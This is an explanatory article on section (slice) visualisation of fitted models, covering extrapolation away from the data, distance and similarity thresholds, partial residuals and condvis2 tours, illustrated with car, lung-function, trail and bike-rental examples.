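# Sections through a model's input space: inspecting learned models near real data and away from it

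## What a section through a fitted model is

A section through a fitted model is a view of the model's output as one or two inputs vary and the others stay fixed. As O'Connell observed in *Conditional Visualisation for Statistical Models* (2017), a doctoral thesis on the technique, anatomists, radiologists and engineers all cut sections to reveal hidden detail. Each image in a magnetic resonance scan of a head, for example, leaves out most of the head but shows an interior that no picture of the outside could. Statisticians do the same with a mathematical function. The technique works on any model that returns an output for whatever input an analyst supplies, including image classifiers and language models.

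### From a surface to a curve

A fitted model is a function f. An analyst begins with records of past cases, each with inputs (predictors) and an outcome (the response). A fitting procedure then chooses f so that its outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. The fitted function returns an output for any combination of inputs, including combinations not in the records.

The graph of f is a curve when f has one input and a surface when it has two, and a computer can draw the surface in perspective or as a contour map. With three inputs, the graph needs a fourth axis and cannot be drawn in these ways. In *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2017) address this problem by drawing lower-dimensional sections of the graph.

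Their example uses a small table of cars that generations of statistics students have met. According to R Documentation's *Motor Trend Car Road Tests*, it covers 32 cars, all 1973–74 models, with figures from a 1974 issue of the magazine *Motor Trend*. Three columns matter here: fuel economy in miles per US gallon (mpg), weight in thousands of pounds (wt) and gross horsepower (hp). The simplest model of fuel economy on the other two is a linear regression, and *5.3 Computation*, a teaching page on regression in the R language, gives its coefficients. Rounded, the model is

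mpg = 37.227 − 0.03177 × hp − 3.878 × wt

The graph of this function is a tilted plane above a floor marked out in weight and horsepower. Now fix horsepower at 200. The horsepower term becomes a constant, 6.354, and the formula shrinks to

mpg = 30.87 − 3.88 × wt

which is a straight line. The model's output for a 200-horsepower car of 3,000 pounds is 19.2 miles per gallon, and for one of 4,000 pounds it is 15.4. In geometric terms, an upright plane standing at 200 horsepower has cut through the surface, and the line is where the two meet.

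Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, set out the general form. The analyst divides the inputs x into two groups. The section variables, indexed by S, are the one or two inputs that vary. The conditioning variables, indexed by C, are all the rest, and the analyst holds them fixed. The list of values at which they stand is the section point, u_C. The section is then the graph of

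f(x_S, x_C = u_C)

against x_S, which software computes at a grid of values of x_S. In the car example the section variable is weight, the conditioning variable is horsepower, and the section point is the single number 200. A model with ten inputs and one section variable would have a section point of nine numbers. Every such list defines a different section, so as soon as one conditioning variable is continuous a model has infinitely many of them.

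For the linear car model, having so many possible sections hardly matters. Moving the section point from 200 horsepower to 100 raises the line by about 3.2 miles per gallon without changing its slope, so an analyst who has seen one section along weight knows the shape of all the others. In more flexible models, the shape can change from one section to another. Hurley and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to air-quality records, with ozone as the output and wind and solar radiation as the inputs, and cut it along wind. As they lowered solar radiation from 250 to 150 and then to 50, ozone depended less on wind. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. An analyst has to compare several sections to see it.

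### Projections and data subgroups

A projection also turns something high-dimensional into a flat picture, but it flattens all the data onto a plane, like a shadow on a wall. A scatterplot of fuel economy against weight for all 32 cars is a projection. It includes every car but doesn't show which ones are powerful. A section at 200 horsepower shows only what lies at 200 horsepower, without distortion.

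Furnas and Buja (1994), in *Prosection views*, found that projections easily display structure of low dimension, while sections easily display structure of low codimension. An object's codimension is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus the object's own. A bent wire in a room has dimension one and codimension two. Its shadow shows its shape fairly clearly, but a plane through the room meets it in a few dots at most. The shell of a hollow ball has dimension two and codimension one. Its shadow is a filled disc, just like a solid ball's, and only a cut shows a ring with nothing inside.

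The graph of a model with p inputs is a p-dimensional surface in a space of p + 1 dimensions. Its codimension is one however large p is, so a cut gives a curve even through a model with thirty inputs. The recorded cases are isolated points of dimension zero, and a cut will usually miss all of them.

A data subgroup is a set of real cases that share a property, such as the cars in the table with eight cylinders. An analyst can average their fuel economy or measure a model's error on them, but the subgroup itself doesn't include a model, unlike a section, which is taken through a model and may well contain no real cases. The terms are easy to confuse because Hurley and colleagues use "slice" to mean a section, while many machine-learning papers use it to mean a data subgroup.

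### Support and extrapolation

Most sections contain no observations, which O'Connell treats as the main difficulty with the whole approach. O'Connell points out that this is true even of the standard illustration, since no car in the table has exactly 200 horsepower. Exact matches are more likely in a well-designed experiment, where the experimenter sets the inputs and can give many cases the same values. They are also common when the conditioning variables are categorical, as with four, six or eight cylinders. For measured quantities they are rare, and each further conditioning variable makes them rarer, since a case must match on all of them at once. Hurley and colleagues warn that arbitrary section points will yield mostly empty sections as the number of conditioning variables grows.

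The curve looks equally reliable near real data and away from it. The car formula gives 25.1 miles per gallon for a 200-horsepower car weighing 1,500 pounds, whether or not such a car has ever been built.

The support of a model's data is the part of input space where observed or realistic inputs occur. A part with no observed input nearby is an empty region. Extrapolation is the model's output at a point outside the support. With a single input, such a point usually lies beyond the largest or smallest recorded value, which matches the everyday sense of extrapolation. With several inputs, a point can also be outside the support when each value is ordinary but the combination is not.

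O'Connell and colleagues give an example from records of lung health in children. The output is the volume of air a child can force out in one second, and the inputs are gender, age, height and whether the child smokes. They fitted a support vector machine, a flexible model, and took sections along the smoking input. For a boy aged 14 and 67 inches tall, the model's output is slightly lower for a smoker than for a non-smoker, and the data include both smokers and non-smokers near this section, though fewer smokers. For a girl aged 6 and 55 inches tall, the output is higher for a smoker. The data included six-year-olds and smokers but no six-year-old smokers, so an analyst who checked the inputs one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

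Some points on a section are impossible as well as unobserved. Hurley, in *Model exploration using conditional visualization*, modelled the number of people using a trail in Massachusetts, with each day's high and low temperatures among the inputs. On the hottest day, the high was 97°F and the low was 71°F. If a section holds that low fixed and varies the high from 40°F to 97°F, the model still returns predictions for the impossible days when the high is below the low.

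An extrapolated output may be correct, but we cannot check it against the recorded cases, and the shape of the curve there may reflect the fitting procedure more than the real relationship. O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2016), in the preprint of *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, compared two models of a power plant's electrical output, a support vector machine and a sum of smooth curves, on the same section. The two curves agreed near the observations and looked quite different elsewhere. Where they differ, at most one can be right, and we cannot tell which from these data.

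Almost no observation lies exactly on a section, so analysts usually plot the observations within a chosen distance of the section point to show which parts of the curve have data to support them.

### Where the technique came from

Plots that show the effect of one input while accounting for the others are about a century old. O'Connell traces one family, partial residual plots, to charts that Ezekiel published in 1924. Partial residual plots apply to additive models, in which the output is a sum of separate contributions from each input. The analyst subtracts the estimated contributions of the other inputs from every recorded outcome, which moves all the cases onto a single section. This makes good use of scarce data but depends on the model being right. If its estimates for the other inputs are wrong, the points end up in the wrong places, and if the inputs interact, there are no separate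 contributions to subtract.

In the 1990s several statisticians tried selecting cases instead of adjusting them. In 1994 Furnas and Buja studied compositions of sections and projections, which they called "prosections". In *Graphics for Studying Net Effects of Regression Predictors* (1995), Cook proposed methods in which the analyst brushes cases, dragging a box over points in one plot to select the same cases in another. Hurley describes the resulting conditional regression plots as close relatives of the modern section. They show the observations whose conditioning values fall in a region around a chosen point, but no fitted curve. Because the analyst brushed a plot of at most two conditioning variables, the method suited only small problems. To address this, Cook first condensed the inputs into a few informative combinations.

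Trellis displays, which followed in 1996, arrange many small plots in rows and columns, each for a different setting of the conditioning variables. O'Connell draws two for the car table, both plotting fuel economy against weight. The first conditions on the number of cylinders and has three panels, each containing only cars with the same number of cylinders. The second conditions on the time a car takes to cover a quarter of a mile, which is continuous, so it uses overlapping intervals, known as shingles. With six intervals, the last covers almost half the range of times, so the cars in that panel are not very alike. Narrower intervals would leave panels with few or no cars. Matching times exactly could require as many panels as there are cars, most with no more than one point.

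Trellis displays were mainly a way to look at data. In 2004 a variant called CARTscans put fitted models in the panels as coloured contour maps, but it had to average the model over intervals of any continuous conditioning variable. Individual conditional expectation plots, from 2015, avoid this averaging by drawing an exact section for every recorded case on one chart, whereas an older kind of plot shows only the average of these curves. The chart soon becomes crowded, and O'Connell found it very hard to tell which curves the data support.

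The condvis software, which O'Connell and colleagues described in 2017, shows the exact curve together with the nearby observations. It displays one section at a time, and the user moves the section point by clicking on plots of the conditioning variables. The user can watch the curve change as the section point moves, but cannot compare sections side by side as in a trellis. In their 2016 preprint, O'Connell and colleagues judged that choosing sections by hand would work for no more than 20 or 25 conditioning variables. The successor to condvis, condvis2, which Hurley and colleagues presented in 2021, adds algorithms that choose section points for the user, and they consider it useful for models with up to 30 inputs. For larger models, they recommend choosing the inputs that matter most to the model's predictions and leaving the rest at their initial values throughout. They warn that if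 the inputs are chosen carelessly, the curve will not represent the model's fit for all the observations drawn beside it.

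## Drawing a section and choosing which observations to show

Hurley et al. and O'Connell describe nearly the same procedure for drawing a section with its nearby observations. The analyst standardises the inputs, picks the section variables and fixes the section point. The software then computes the curve, measures each observation's distance from the section point, and fades or drops the distant ones. The car table is small enough to check most of these steps by hand.

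### Computing the curve

Distances between observations depend on the units of the inputs. In the car table, a horsepower gap of 50 is numerically larger than a weight gap of 2 (in thousands of pounds), although the weight gap is more unusual. The standard remedy divides each numeric input by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread around their average. One standard deviation in this table is about 69 horsepower, or 980 pounds, so the two gaps become 0.7 and 2.0. Only the distance calculation uses these rescaled values, and the model still receives the original ones. Hurley and colleagues warn that the standard deviation may be a poor unit for highly skewed inputs. A few very large values inflate it, which makes ordinary cases look closer together than they are.

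The next step is to choose the section variables. Hurley and colleagues recommend inputs that matter a lot to the model's predictions, as judged by a standard measure of variable importance. For a section along two variables, they suggest a pair that interact strongly.

The analyst can set the section point by typing in values, clicking on plots of the conditioning variables or copying an observation. By default, the R package condvis2 starts from the medoid, the observation with the smallest total distance to all the others. Another R package, visreg, starts from the median of each numeric input and the most common value of each category. Hurley points out that there may be no observations at or near that combination, even though each value is typical.

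The software then computes the curve on a grid, which has a default size of 50 in *Package 'condvis2'* (Hurley, OConnell and Domijan, 2022). With two section variables, the grid is two-dimensional, and the software displays the result as a coloured map or a surface. If the section variable is categorical, such as whether a child smokes, the software computes one output for each category instead of a curve.

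### Measuring distance to the section point

The distance runs over the conditioning variables only. A 1,600-pound car and a 5,000-pound car with the same horsepower are equally close to a section along weight, and each appears above its own weight. With a single conditioning variable, the distance is simply the gap in standard deviations. With several, the software has to combine the gaps into one number. The two usual ways are

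Euclidean distance: d = √[(u₁ − x₁)² + (u₂ − x₂)² + …]

maximum norm: d = the largest of |u₁ − x₁|, |u₂ − x₂|, …

where the u's are the standardised values of the section point and the x's are those of the observation. Take an observation that differs from the section point by 0.6 on one conditioning variable and 0.3 on another. Its Euclidean distance is √(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.67. Its distance under the maximum norm is 0.6, because only the largest gap counts.

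The choice between Euclidean distance and the maximum norm matters more as the number of conditioning variables grows. With two variables, the points within a Euclidean distance of 1 form a disc that covers 79% of the square formed by the points within 1 under the maximum norm. With ten, the ball fills only about 0.25% of the cube, so Euclidean distance admits far fewer cases. An observation that is 0.3 away on each of 15 variables has a Euclidean distance of 1.16 but a maximum-norm distance of only 0.3. However, under the maximum norm, a case that is 0.9 away on all 15 variables is as distant as one that is 0.9 away on a single variable and identical on the rest. O'Connell notes that the maximum norm selects essentially the same cases as a trellis display with an interval on each variable. The condvis2 application uses this norm by default.

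With either of these distances, condvis2 shows an observation only if it matches the section point in every categorical variable, and gives any other observation an infinite distance. Hurley and colleagues give an example with 750 records of bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, using temperature as the section variable. The first section shows only good-weather working days in the summer of 2011 with humidity and wind speed within one standard deviation of the section point. Season, weather, working day, holiday and year can combine in 96 ways, so each combination has fewer than eight records on average, even before filtering by humidity and wind speed.

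With many categorical inputs, then, exact matching can leave nothing on the plot. For such data Hurley and colleagues offer a version of the Gower distance, named after the statistician who proposed the original in 1971:

d = Σ |u_k − x_k| / R_k + (number of categories that differ)

The sum runs over the numeric conditioning variables, and R_k is the kth variable's largest recorded value minus its smallest. Horsepower in the table has a range of 283. For a section along weight at 200 horsepower and eight cylinders, the Maserati Bora, with eight cylinders and 335 horsepower, has a distance of 135/283, or 0.48. The Ferrari Dino has 175 horsepower but only six cylinders, so its distance is 25/283 + 1, or 1.09. One mismatched category adds as much to the distance as the whole range of a numeric input, which here is more than twice what a difference of 135 horsepower adds.

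The older condvis software let the analyst choose a constant, λ, to add to the numeric distance for every categorical mismatch. Setting λ to zero removes the categories' effect on the distance, and a very large λ restores exact matching. O'Connell concedes that using a single constant ignores the relative importance of different mismatches. A mismatch is more likely on an input with many categories than on an evenly split yes-or-no input.

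### From distance to similarity score

The software converts each distance into a similarity score,

s = max(0, 1 − d/σ)

where σ is the threshold, the distance at which an observation disappears from the plot. An observation exactly on the section scores 1. The score falls in a straight line to zero at σ and stays there. With σ = 1, the observation at (0.6, 0.3) from the section point scores 0.33 under Euclidean distance and 0.40 under the maximum norm. One at (0.8, 0.8) scores 0.20 under the maximum norm but zero under Euclidean distance, because it lies 1.13 away. Under the Gower distance, one mismatch uses up a threshold of 1 completely, so an analyst who wants to see mismatched cases has to set σ higher.

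The score determines how strongly the software draws each point. In condvis2, the points with the highest scores keep their full colour and the rest fade in steps towards the white background. The older condvis drew points black up to 0.3σ, dark grey up to 0.7σ and light grey up to σ, so the observation at (0.6, 0.3) would be dark grey under either distance. O'Connell plots the closest cases last so that they lie on top. On a coloured map, where faded points would be hard to see, condvis2 shrinks low-scoring points instead. According to R-universe's *Introduction to condvis2*, a large point whose colour clashes with the map around it marks a place where the model fits poorly.

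Hurley and colleagues use the similarity score only for display, so it doesn't affect the model or the curve. Some other methods, such as the lime algorithm, use similarity in their calculations. Lime explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to sampled data near the case, and gives closer samples more weight.

### What a small or large threshold costs

The car section at 200 horsepower shows the trade-off. The last column of the table gives the difference in the model's output, at equal weight, between the least and most powerful cars on the plot.

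| σ | Cars drawn | Their horsepower | Lightest car drawn | Difference due to horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 180–215 | 3,730 lb | 1.1 mpg |
| 1 | 14 | 150–264 | 2,770 lb | 3.6 mpg |
| 3 | 32 | 52–335 | 1,513 lb | 9.0 mpg |

At σ = 0.3, the five cars shown are good matches, but they are all heavy, so the plot can't be used to check the curve below 3,730 pounds. At σ = 3, the plot shows cars along the whole curve, but some have barely a quarter of the horsepower used to draw it. Those cars would lie well above the line even if the linear model were exactly right. A threshold that is too large can therefore make a good model look bad and hide the fact that a region has no data.

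Hurley and colleagues give a similar warning about models that predict whether patients have glaucoma, an eye disease. On a map of the model's output along two eye measurements, some patients with the disease may appear in an area the model labels healthy. This does not prove the model misclassified them, because their other measurements differ from those at the section point, and the model may have been right at their actual values. Setting σ to zero leaves only patients whose other measurements match the section point exactly, so any mismatch between a patient's colour and the colour of the surrounding area is then a real error.

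A large σ also weakens the fading. With σ = 1, observations at distances of 0.2 and 0.8 score 0.8 and 0.2. With σ = 5, they score 0.96 and 0.84, which look almost the same on a plot. O'Connell calls the choice of σ rather arbitrary and suggests making it as small as possible while keeping enough data to see a pattern. A slider in condvis2 lets the analyst try several values. Trying several is probably the best safeguard, because a pattern that appears only at a large σ may come from differences in the conditioning variables.

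Hurley and colleagues also mention changing the curve instead of the points. The software could compute a separate curve for every nearby observation, using that observation's own conditioning values, and draw the average. The curve and points would then refer to the same cases, but the curve would no longer be an exact section.

### Inputs left out of the distance

In models with more than about 30 inputs, the less important ones stay at their initial values throughout. Hurley and colleagues call this hidden group F. It has no plots of its own and plays no part in the distance, but the model still receives its initial values, u_F, and the curve becomes

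f(x_S, x_C = u_C, x_F = u_F)

A point on such a plot resembles the section point on the variables in C but can have any values for those in F.

In the car model, hiding horsepower can make an accurate prediction look wrong. Suppose the analyst hides horsepower, fixes it at 200 and draws the section along weight. No conditioning variables remain, so every car scores 1 and appears in full colour. The Honda Civic weighs 1,615 pounds and gets 30.4 miles per gallon. The curve is at 24.6 for that weight, so the model appears to be off by almost 6 miles per gallon. But the Civic has 52 horsepower, and with that value the model predicts 29.3, an error of 1.1.

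Hidden inputs can also make a curve look better supported by data than it is. Dozens of strongly coloured points may surround the curve even though no recorded case resembles the hidden values. The whole curve is then an extrapolation, and the fading does not show this.

The danger is small if the hidden inputs barely affect the output. Hurley suggests fixing each one at its median or most common category. Varying them from one section to the next would bring them closer to real cases, but the curve would then move for reasons the display does not show.

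### Smoking and lung function in children

The records of children's lung health from the previous section show what nearby observations contribute. According to CourseKata's *Forced Expiratory Volume (FEV) Data*, they cover 654 young people aged 3 to 19 in the East Boston area in the mid-to-late 1970s. In Kahn's (2005) teaching example based on these records, the 65 smokers could force out an average of 3.28 litres of air in one second, against 2.57 litres for the 589 non-smokers, so the averages alone make the smokers' lungs look better.

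They were also older, and older children have larger lungs. When Kahn used a linear regression to compare children of the same age, smokers came out 0.21 litres lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.37. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Also adjusting for gender and height reduced the gap to 0.13 litres. Both figures are averages over all ages, but a section can show whether the model's output follows the same pattern for a particular kind of child.

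It does at age 14 but not at age 6, according to the sections that O'Connell and colleagues took through their support vector machine. The age-14 result holds for either gender, and the recorded volumes of the nearby children seem to agree with the model. The age-6 section shows no observations in the column for smokers.

On a web page about the same data, O'Connell found the same thing at age 8, and explained that the prediction there depends mostly on the model's assumption of local smoothness, which means that similar inputs give similar outputs. The closest smokers in the data are older children with larger lungs, which is probably why the output for a six-year-old smoker is so high.

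A much simpler model goes wrong in the same way. One of Kahn's regressions allows the difference between smokers and non-smokers to change with age:

volume = 0.2534 + 0.2426 × age + 1.9436 × smoker − 0.1627 × age × smoker

"Smoker" is 1 for a child who smokes and 0 otherwise. The two smoking terms add up to −0.33 litres at age 14 and +0.97 at age 6, where they raise the output from 1.7 litres to 2.7. The lines for smokers and non-smokers cross at about age 12 and extend down to ages at which nobody in the data smoked. When Kahn added gender and height to the formula, the change in the smoking terms with age was no longer statistically significant.

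If the threshold σ were large enough, older smokers would appear on the section for the six-year-old girl, and their high volumes would seem to confirm the model's output. The age-14 section is also limited, because the children reported their own smoking and the study was observational. It shows an association in the model that nearby data support, but it doesn't show that smoking caused the difference.

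### Why partial residuals mislead about fit

Instead of selecting nearby observations, some software draws every observation on every section, as a partial residual. The visreg package does this for models of any kind. Hurley gives the height at which it plots observation i:

f(x_iS, x_C = u_C) + (y_i − ŷ_i)

The first term is the height of the curve at the observation's own value of the section variable. The term in brackets is the model's error for that observation, meaning the recorded outcome minus the model's output at the observation's actual inputs. If a model of trail use predicts 40 too few users for a dry day with a high of 75°F, that day's point appears 40 above the curve at 75°F on every section, including those for days of heavy rain.

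The method hides gaps in the data even when the model is additive, as statisticians designed it for. O'Connell modeled fuel economy as the sum of a smooth curve in weight and a constant for each number of cylinders. The partial residual plot shows all 32 cars along one continuous curve. Splitting the plot by cylinders shows that the cars at the two ends of the curve have different numbers of cylinders. The heaviest four-cylinder car weighs 3,190 pounds and the lightest eight-cylinder car weighs 3,170, so almost the whole heavier half of the curve is extrapolation for four-cylinder cars.

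Hurley compared the two kinds of display using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and 90 days of records from the Massachusetts trail. The model's inputs were the day's high temperature, low temperature and rainfall. Hurley took three sections along the high temperature: one for dry days with a low of 32°F, one for dry days with a low of 61°F, and one for days with a low of 65°F and 1.4 inches of rain. The two displays had identical curves and differed only in their points.

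With partial residuals, each day lies the same distance above or below the curve in all three plots, whatever its low temperature or rainfall. The plots suggest that the model is biased on days with highs below 60°F. With nearby observations, most of the points below 60°F in the first section also lie under the curve, but they are pale, which means they are not very close to the section point. Hurley moved the section point around and established that these were days with some rain. Fewer people use the trail on such days, and the curve is for dry days, which explains the apparent bias. A partial residual plot doesn't fade points, so its user would have had no reason to look for this explanation.

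The two displays differ most on the third section, for unusually hot and wet days. One shows only the few observations near the section, while the partial residual display shows all 90 days. Hurley concludes from the scarcity of nearby observations that the curve there is largely extrapolation.

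## Finding sections that contain data

A single click can leave a section with almost no data. In the bicycle-rental example, Hurley and colleagues started from a humidity of 58% and a wind speed of 11.8 kilometres an hour. When they moved the section point to 90% and 10 kilometres an hour, without changing the season, year, weather or type of day, only one faint observation remained on the plot. That model has just eight inputs. With more inputs, most combinations of values an analyst might type in are far from all the data, so condvis2 includes algorithms that choose section points from the data.

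### Why arbitrary section points fail

Laa, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Hole or Grain?*, give a formula for how many points to expect near a section in an idealised case. Suppose that N points fill a ball of radius R evenly, in a space with one dimension for each of p inputs. A flat, two-dimensional section passes through the centre, so there are two section variables and p − 2 conditioning variables. The number of points within a Euclidean distance h of the section is, on average,

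N_S = (N/2) × (h/R)^(p−2) × (p − (p−2)(h/R)²)

Here h does the job of the threshold σ, but in the same units as R instead of standard deviations.

The formula comes from adding up thin layers of the ball. The points at distance r from the section form a shell in the p − 2 conditioning dimensions, whose size grows as r^(p−3). At each position on the shell, the two section variables can range over a disc of area π(R² − r²) within the ball. Multiplying the shell's size by the disc's area, summing from r = 0 to r = h and dividing by the volume of the ball gives the share of points within distance h of the section.

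The factor that matters most is (h/R)^(p−2). Each extra input multiplies the count by roughly h/R. The table shows the effect for 10,000 points.

| Inputs (p) | Points within h = 0.3R | h/R needed to include a tenth of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,365 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 639 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.81 |
| 3,072 | effectively none | 0.9987 |

A threshold of 0.3R is not especially strict, since in a ten-dimensional ball it equals 1.04 standard deviations of each input, close to the default of 1 in condvis2. Collecting more data helps only to a limited extent, because to have 30 points near the section at this threshold, an analyst would need about 100,000 observations with ten inputs and more than 8 billion with twenty.

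Raising the threshold brings points back into the section, but they are no longer similar to the section point. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. In a ball with that many dimensions, a section includes a tenth of the points only if the threshold is 99.87% of the radius R. The closest of 10,000 points would typically be about 0.996R from the section. All the points are almost equally far away, so calling some of them "nearby" means very little.

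An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Laa, Cook and Valencia's *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (2019), approximates the share of points near a thin section as ½(h/R)^(p−2). This shorter version of the formula leaves out the factor p and is easy to misuse. With ten inputs and h = 0.3R, it gives 0.3 points out of 10,000 instead of 3. The omission also affects their software, which by default sets h to 0.1^(1/(p−2)) for a ball of radius 1 to try to keep the share of points roughly constant as inputs are added. By the full formula, the share rises from 15% with three inputs to 30% with twenty.

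Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so these figures are only a guide. They tend to be too high for sections away from the centre, which usually have fewer points near them. Real data also form clumps. Heavy cars tend to have powerful engines, so a car that matches the section point on weight will probably be close on horsepower too. A section through a clump can therefore have many more observations than the formula predicts, while one between clumps may have none, so it is better to put the section point where there are observations.

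### Choosing by hand

The plots of the conditioning variables can help somewhat in finding sections that contain data. The original condvis software, by O'Connell and colleagues, pairs the variables so that the scatterplots reveal as many empty combinations as possible. For each pair, it draws the tightest convex outline around the observations and divides its area by that of the rectangle that just contains them. If the ratio is close to 1, the scatterplot is no more useful than two separate histograms. A low ratio means that many combinations look safe on the histograms but have no data near them. For two categorical variables, the software instead uses the share of possible combinations that occur in the data. It then pairs the most strongly related variables first and uses each variable once.

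The user of condvis2 can also double-click on a scatterplot to move the section point to the closest observation on that plot. But each scatterplot shows only two variables, so with 14 conditioning variables, a section point could be close to many observations on all seven plots and still be far from every observation when all the variables are considered together. O'Connell and colleagues found that it soon becomes hard to choose interesting sections by hand, or to be confident of having explored the data properly. A computer could generate sections throughout the data, but they expected that there would be far too many sections for anyone to look at. They suggested that the computer might rank the sections and show only the best, or put them in order and play them as an animation.

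### How the tours work

The tours in condvis2 combine these two ideas. A tour is an ordered series of section points that an algorithm chooses. The analyst picks the section variables, the algorithm and the number of section points. The package manual, *Interactive Conditional Visualization for Supervised and Unsupervised Models in Shiny* (Hurley, OConnell and Domijan, 2022), gives the default number as 10.

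The simplest tour uses the conditioning values of randomly chosen observations as section points. Each section then has at least one observation exactly on it, but some of the chosen observations may be unusual cases with no neighbours, and several may come from the same crowded region.

The k-means tour spreads its stops more evenly over the data. The software first standardises the numeric conditioning variables and turns each category into a column of zeros and ones. It then places as many centres as the tour has stops, assigns every observation to its closest centre, and moves each centre to the average of the observations assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving, then uses them as the section points. For a categorical variable, the section point takes the most common category among the observations assigned to that centre.

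Because a k-means centre is an average, it need not coincide with any observation. If a cluster were shaped like a ring, its centre would be in the hole. The k-medoids tour avoids this by using each cluster's medoid, which is always an actual observation. To find the medoids, the software has to compute the distance between every pair of observations, and by default it does this for at most 4,000 randomly chosen rows. Hurley and colleagues stress that neither method has to identify real groups in the data, as long as it takes the tour to places where there are observations.

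Other tours look for places where a model may be going wrong. The lack-of-fit tour gives each observation a score,

largest value of |y − ŷ| over all the models

where y is the recorded outcome and ŷ is a model's prediction for that observation. The observations with the highest scores become the stops. If the outcome is a category, the tour uses observations that a model has put in the wrong one.

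For the linear car model, a lack-of-fit tour with three stops would visit the Toyota Corolla, the Fiat 128 and the Chrysler Imperial. All three get 5.5 to 5.9 more miles per gallon than the model predicts. The Corolla and the Fiat, at 1,835 and 2,200 pounds, are two of the lighter cars in the table, and the Chrysler, at 5,345 pounds, is one of the heaviest. The model's straight line is too low at both ends of the weight range, so the real relationship is probably curved. The tour is a little wasteful because the Corolla has 65 horsepower and the Fiat 66, which makes two of the three sections almost identical.

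To compare models with each other, an analyst can use a tour of the observations on which they disagree most. The score is

largest value of |ŷ′ − ŷ| over all pairs of models

and doesn't involve the recorded outcome. For categories, the software looks for observations to which the models assign the most different labels, or for which their probabilities differ most.

This tour compares predictions only at recorded observations, so it can easily miss disagreements between models, which are often greatest where there are no observations. In *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours*, Laa, Aumann and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear classifier and a random forest to four body measurements of penguins from three species. They then moved a section to a bill depth 1.5 standard deviations below the average, where nearly all the observed penguins are Gentoos. The linear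 classifier labelled most of the section Gentoo, but the random forest divided it among all three species. The researchers concluded that the models had filled in the empty space in very different ways.

The manual lists a few more tours, including ones through the observations with the highest or lowest outcomes. Another moves in equal steps along one conditioning variable and keeps the others fixed. It is useful for seeing an interaction, but its section points may be far from the data.

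Once the software has chosen the section points, it usually puts similar ones next to each other so that the curve doesn't jump from one to the next. For a smoother animation, it can add evenly spaced points between them, four by default, with categorical variables changing value halfway. The original condvis, which O'Connell and colleagues updated in March 2026, builds its default tour in much the same way, by finding cluster centres, ordering them and adding points between them. The added points can lie in regions without data even when the chosen points don't. If one chosen point is among small, cheap houses and the next among large, expensive ones, the path between them may pass through combinations of size and price that nobody has recorded.

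### How much data the tours find

Hurley and colleagues tested three of these tours on four datasets, each with 2,000 rows and 15 numeric variables. Two contained real data, on house sales in Ames, Iowa, and decathlon results. The other two were simulated, with every variable independent of the rest. Each tour had 30 section points, and the threshold was 1 under the maximum norm. The table gives the average number of observations visible on a section.

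| Data | Random observations | k-means centres | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames houses | 16.0 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| Decathlon | 8.2 | 23.3 | 22.4 |
| Simulated, normal | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Simulated, uniform | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

In the normal data, a section at a random observation shows only that observation. Two values of a variable count as near if they are within one standard deviation of each other, which has a 52% chance of happening for independent values from a normal distribution. The chance of being near on all 15 variables is 0.52^15, or about 1 in 18,000, and there are only 1,999 other observations. Clustering can't help much because the data has no clumps.

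The Ames sections contain far more data because house measurements are correlated. A house with a large floor area, for example, is likely to have more rooms and a bigger garage, so a match on one variable makes a match on the others more likely. Using k-means centres instead of random observations doubles the average again, from 16.0 to 33.6.

Most of these observations would look faint on the plot because few closely match the section point. The similarity scores on an Ames section at a k-means centre add up to 8.4 on average, or 0.25 per visible house. At that score, a house differs from the section point by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the variable where the gap is largest. In the decathlon data, the average score is only 0.13.

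A tour also leaves out much of the data. In both real datasets, the 30 sections of a cluster-based tour together showed just over a quarter of the observations. A model could behave oddly for many of the others without the analyst noticing. The condvis2 package has a function that plots roughly how many observations are visible on each section and what proportion of the data appears anywhere on the tour. It seems sensible to run it before drawing conclusions from any tour.

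### Turning the section

The condvis2 tours move the section point but always cut along the inputs the analyst has chosen. The slice tour that Laa and colleagues presented in 2019 normally keeps the section at the centre of the data and turns it, so the section can run diagonally through several inputs at once. The software highlights observations close to the current plane.

Sections are useful for data with a pattern hidden in the middle. One example is a simulated dataset of pollen measurements with five variables, which statisticians received as a challenge at a conference in 1986. An ordinary projection generally hides the pattern at the centre, but zooming in on a very thin section reveals the word "EUREKA".

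In *Hole or Grain?*, Laa and colleagues automated the search for such sections. Their method divides the plane into bins and compares the share of all nearby points that falls in each bin with the share of all more distant points that does. It then rotates the plane to maximise the difference, ignoring differences small enough to be due to chance. Depending on the setting, the search favours sections with a hole in the data or an unusually dense patch.

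The method needs a lot of data, for the reason given by the slice formula. The researchers applied it to simulated points in up to seven dimensions. They advise reducing the number of inputs first if there are more than seven, and they do not recommend the method for small samples. The sections it finds can also be hard to interpret. In a particle-physics model with seven parameters, the search found a section with a clear boundary between possible and impossible parameter values, but the section mixed all seven parameters, so its horizontal axis is harder to understand than one that shows a single input such as temperature or weight.

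### From sections to a better model

The bicycle-rental study shows what an analyst can do with sections that contain many data points. Hurley and colleagues fitted models to 60% of the 750 records and kept the rest for testing. They started with a linear model without interactions and a random forest. The random forest's error was half that of the linear model.

They first took a section along temperature and year. In autumn, the nearby observations show fewer rentals on warmer days. The linear model can't reproduce this, because without interactions it uses the same temperature slope in every season. The random forest's predictions fall above 15°C, though apparently not steeply enough. Below 15°C there are no observations near the section, and the researchers would not trust either model there.

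Next they cut the random forest along temperature and humidity together and moved the section point between seasons and years. In spring 2011, predicted rentals depended mainly on temperature and hardly on humidity. In spring 2012, they were higher, especially at higher temperatures. In autumn 2012, high humidity reduced them. The joint effect of temperature and humidity therefore changes over time, which is a three-way interaction. The pattern was much the same in other weather and on weekends and holidays.

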